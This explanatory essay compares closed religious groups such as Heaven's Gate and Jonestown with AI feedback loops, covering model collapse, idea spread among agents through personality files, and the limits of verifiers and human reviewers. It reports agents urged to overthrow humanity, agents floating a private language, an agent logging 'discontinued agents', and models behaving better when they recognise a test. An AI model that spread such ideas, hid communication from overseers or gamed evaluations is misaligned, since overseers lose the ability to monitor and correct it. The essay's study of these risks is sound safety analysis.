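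## What the human cases can and cannot show about AI systems

A one-paragraph warning in an agent's personality file stopped almost all the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread. A similar warning would probably have done little at Heaven's Gate, whose members already believed that hostile spirits caused their doubts. Closed information loops that look alike can respond very differently to the same remedy, so it matters which parts we compare.

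### The loops part by part

| Part | Closed religious group | Model trained on its own outputs | Running model or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of input | The leader, other members and whatever outside news gets in | Text from the model or its predecessors, plus any human data developers add | Earlier messages, other agents, stored notes, users |
| Who interprets it | The leader, a trusted partner or the member herself | Developers, through the filters they choose | The model, with fixed weights |
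| Who can leave | Members, often at a high cost | Nobody, but developers can discard data | No agent leaves, but an operator can stop one at any time |
| Who leads | Usually a prophet with aims of his own | Nobody, though a verifier's view can act as a target | Often nobody, sometimes whoever wrote the instructions |
| Effect of outside pressure | May confirm the doctrine | New data change the weights | New text changes the output, sometimes only briefly |
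| What ends the loop | Departures, arrests or deaths | Fresh data or a return to an older model | Clearing the context and the stored notes |

The human cases most closely resemble AI systems when outside input arrives but is given no weight. Heaven's Gate members dealt with paying customers and continued to expect a spacecraft. Similarly, an AI agent can receive a search result that contradicts its notes and keep working from the notes.

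Training data can also lose variety in this way. If a developer's filter happens to drop the mildest texts, the average view in the remaining texts becomes more extreme, just as a group becomes more extreme when its moderates leave.

A third similarity is that approval from inside the loop can be mistaken for evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a Moltbook post urging AI agents to go on strike and overthrow humanity. An agent called VulnHunterBot replied several times with the same message, praising the "architecture" and asking how it would cope with many requests at once. A count of supportive replies would have included these, although the agent had evidently not engaged with the post, whereas a check partner at Heaven's Gate listened to the question before giving Applewhite's answer.

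### Where the comparison fails

People differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. If ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous plan, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them objects. If ten copies of a model always react alike, the chance is only 10 per cent. For real copies the chance is in between, because they choose words partly at random and may have different instructions. Similarity can also help, because if a model reliably rejects the plan, all ten copies will reject it, which no group of people could guarantee.

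AI agents have no families, friends or homes to lose, and no passports for a leader to take, but text about loss can still influence them. In one prompt that Papadopoulos and colleagues used to start the spread of concern for AI welfare, the speaker says that if consciousness is a matter of pattern, every truncation of its context is "a partial death". In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent that had begun without the idea reported making a log of discontinued agents to mark that they had existed. This doesn't show that the agent was afraid of anything.

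A running model's weights stay fixed, so an operator can clear an agent's context and notes and restart it. Nobody could reset a member of Heaven's Gate this way after she had spent twenty years learning to distrust her own judgement.

Model collapse also differs from mass killing. It removes rare and extreme cases first, whereas the religious groups adopted beliefs that few of their members would have accepted at the start. The killings had motives that a collapsing image generator lacks, such as Asahara's fear of exposure. Wang and colleagues' two closed systems are more relevant because the models in them became easier to trick into harmful answers, though that is different from acquiring a wish to hurt anyone.

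### From human extremism to learned values

Another argument for learning about AI from these groups does not depend on AI systems having similar information loops. People learn many of their values from experience, as rough habits of approving of some things and disapproving of others. In ordinary life these habits restrain one another. Someone who values loyalty also loves her children and dislikes cruelty, so she seldom takes loyalty to an extreme. Yet in these groups, people who had seemed ordinary did take it to an extreme. Those who died at Heaven's Gate were mostly well educated, and a doctor helped to kill the Sakamoto family. Their earlier moderation must therefore have depended partly on their surroundings.

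Developers also give AI systems values by rough means, using examples and ratings that cover a limited range of situations. A system that behaves moderately in those situations may depend on them for its moderation, as people may depend on their surroundings, and could take one value to an extreme elsewhere. The argument depends on how much of people's moderation came from their surroundings rather than their values.

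Changes of surroundings other than isolation also matter. In imperial China, some sons and daughters cut flesh from their own bodies to make medicinal broth for a sick parent, and others praised them as models of filial piety. They lived in a large society that admired that virtue enough to reward ever more extreme displays of it.

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, argues that ordinary human nature makes every group with an unusual goal drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He discusses an allegation that senior Wikipedia administrators had used a secret mailing list to ban critics, and says that ordinary human nature would explain this if it was true. He compares the drift to rising disorder, as when a house warms up once the air conditioning is off. One reader objected that this comparison would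 require more possible cultish groups than sane ones, which Yudkowsky had not shown. His claim is also hard to test against the rarity of killings, because he treats cultishness as a matter of degree and includes mild cases such as journals that favour well-known authors. He is writing about human groups, so applying his claim to AI needs a further argument.

Knowing about the danger of isolation may not be enough to avoid it. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* discusses cult-like groups among the "rationalists", a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. According to the magazine, he keeps company with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation, but some of his readers arrive looking for an authority they can trust.

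Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, and under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those in training. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai (2018) sees no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses. He worries that even an "aligned" AI, one that tries to do what people want, could corrupt their values by accident. The residents of Jonestown went through a distributional shift when they moved there, since almost everything around them changed within months. If Dai is right, the religious groups are at least as much a warning about what AI systems might do to people as about the systems' own values.

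### Reflection in isolation

Some proposals would have an AI system pursue what people would want after ideal reflection, instead of what they want now. Yudkowsky's version, "coherent extrapolated volition", refers partly to what you would want if you were more the person you wished you were. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how anyone could tell ideal reflection from brainwashing. One of his examples is a closed information loop of nearly identical minds, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and ten more copies check each step.

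People who come out of such a process will usually approve of it, because they judge it by the values it gave them. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Applewhite's followers could probably have approved of their training too, since by 1997 they judged it by what it had taught them. A model that evaluates its own training has the same problem.

The order in which people learn things may matter too. Suppose someone whose view is 0 on a numerical scale reads two books, one arguing for 0.2 and the other for 0.4. She ignores any view more than 0.35 from her own and otherwise moves halfway towards it. If she reads the milder book first, she moves to 0.1, which is close enough to the second book's view that she considers it and ends at 0.25. If she reads the stronger book first, she ignores it, and the milder book then moves her to 0.1.

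One test Carlsmith considers for telling persuasion from manipulation is whether the method would have worked whatever its message. The wordings that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved look suspicious by this test, because their themes were much the same whatever the cause. But people also grow attached to whichever home town they have, and we don't call that manipulation. The test would also miss cases where a message works only through its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists, who then think they have seen the truth.

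A person could reflect in small steps and approve each one before taking the next. This would rule out sudden conversions, but a group whose leader stays slightly ahead of it also moves in small steps, and none of them need seem alarming. Carlsmith allows that different ways of reflecting may lead to similar conclusions. Even if they don't, he doubts that many of his possible selves would end up trying to eat as many bricks as possible, and he thinks it may still make sense to defer to those selves over his present one.

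In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the researcher doubts that long reflection would make everyone more moderate. Some fanatics might decide that giving up their beliefs was the greatest possible evil and use advanced AI to make the world fit those beliefs. Teaching AI systems to do what their owners want would not remove this danger, because it comes from fanatics using obedient systems.

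### The people who left

The strongest evidence against the argument from human extremism is the number of people who refused. About one in six people at the Heaven's Gate meeting in Waldport joined, and by 1997 the group was about a fifth of its peak size. If those proportions held generally, about 3 in 100 people who attended a meeting stayed to the end, even though all the attendees had been curious enough to come. This calculation is rough because members joined at different times, but it suggests that most people's values held up well.

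The resistance shown by most recruits does not transfer neatly to AI, because many copies of one model are not as varied as a hundred different people. If the model resembles the three recruits who stayed, there are no other 97 to object. However, a developer can test a model thousands of times before release, which nobody could do with a recruit.

Some of those who stayed may not have changed their values. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred learned the truth, he would stop caring about the robot but still care about puppies. The Jonestown residents who stood guard against an army that never came were making a similar mistake, and accurate news could have sent them back to work without changing their values. People whom guards forced to take poison are not evidence about changed values either. Asahara's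 disciples are a harder case because they knew whom they were killing, though they also believed something false about the victims' next lives. Where false beliefs caused the harm, the lesson for AI is to protect a system's sources of information as carefully as its goals.

Models also learn from a wider range of material than any person does, including accounts of these groups. This breadth might make their values steadier, but harmful ideas spread among agents running on some models and not others, so we have to test each model.

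### Four external checks

Wang and colleagues propose adding outside data, an external verifier and human review of some outputs, but they don't test any of these remedies, and each can be in place without having any effect.

Fresh data have one advantage over a newspaper at Heaven's Gate, because a model can't decide to distrust its training data. Developers set the outside weight, largely through the share of fresh material. But a filter that favours text that sounds like the model can remove most of that material. Suppose 10 of every 100 texts are human-written, and the filter rejects 95 per cent of the human texts and 20 per cent of the model's own. On average, half a human text and 72 machine texts survive, so the human share falls from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. In the earlier bell-curve example, that share would leave the model with about a third of its original variance instead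 of 91 per cent.

New information reaches a running system only as more text, which the model may discount, so it matters a great deal where that text appears. Ideas spread best from an agent's personality file, and the warning also worked there, so the file is a good place for both a check and an attack.

A verifier can fail by approving nearly everything. If 5 per cent of outputs are unsafe, and the verifier passes 90 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the safe ones, 4.7 per cent of the outputs it passes are still unsafe. It can also make the same mistakes as the model. Wang and colleagues suggest a lightweight verifier that follows written rules, such as a list of banned words and a fixed store of facts. This would be more independent of the model, but they accept that it would miss dangers nobody had thought to write down.

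Human reviewers can notice problems that the rules leave out, but they can't read everything. If one text in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers read 200 at random, there is an 82 per cent chance that they see no harmful text. They may also not understand what they read. On Moltbook, one agent proposed replacing English with a language of 256 symbols, and others suggested improvements. Wang and colleagues treat this as the start of a private language, though a few agents discussing a notation is weak evidence that they would use it. Reviewers also can't act as an independent check if they take their opinions from a chatbot.

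The American consul's private interviews at Jonestown revealed little, because many residents were afraid to speak and Jones had rehearsed them for visitors. An AI model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might similarly behave better during the test, even if nobody has coached it. Outside evaluators may also depend on the people they are checking, as the lawyer Mark Lane depended on the Temple.

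A sound report changes nothing if nobody acts on it, as happened with Deborah Layton Blakey's warning about Jonestown. If evaluators have a 60 per cent chance of finding a fault in an AI system, and the developer has a 20 per cent chance of fixing a fault they find, there is a 12 per cent chance that the evaluation leads to a fix.
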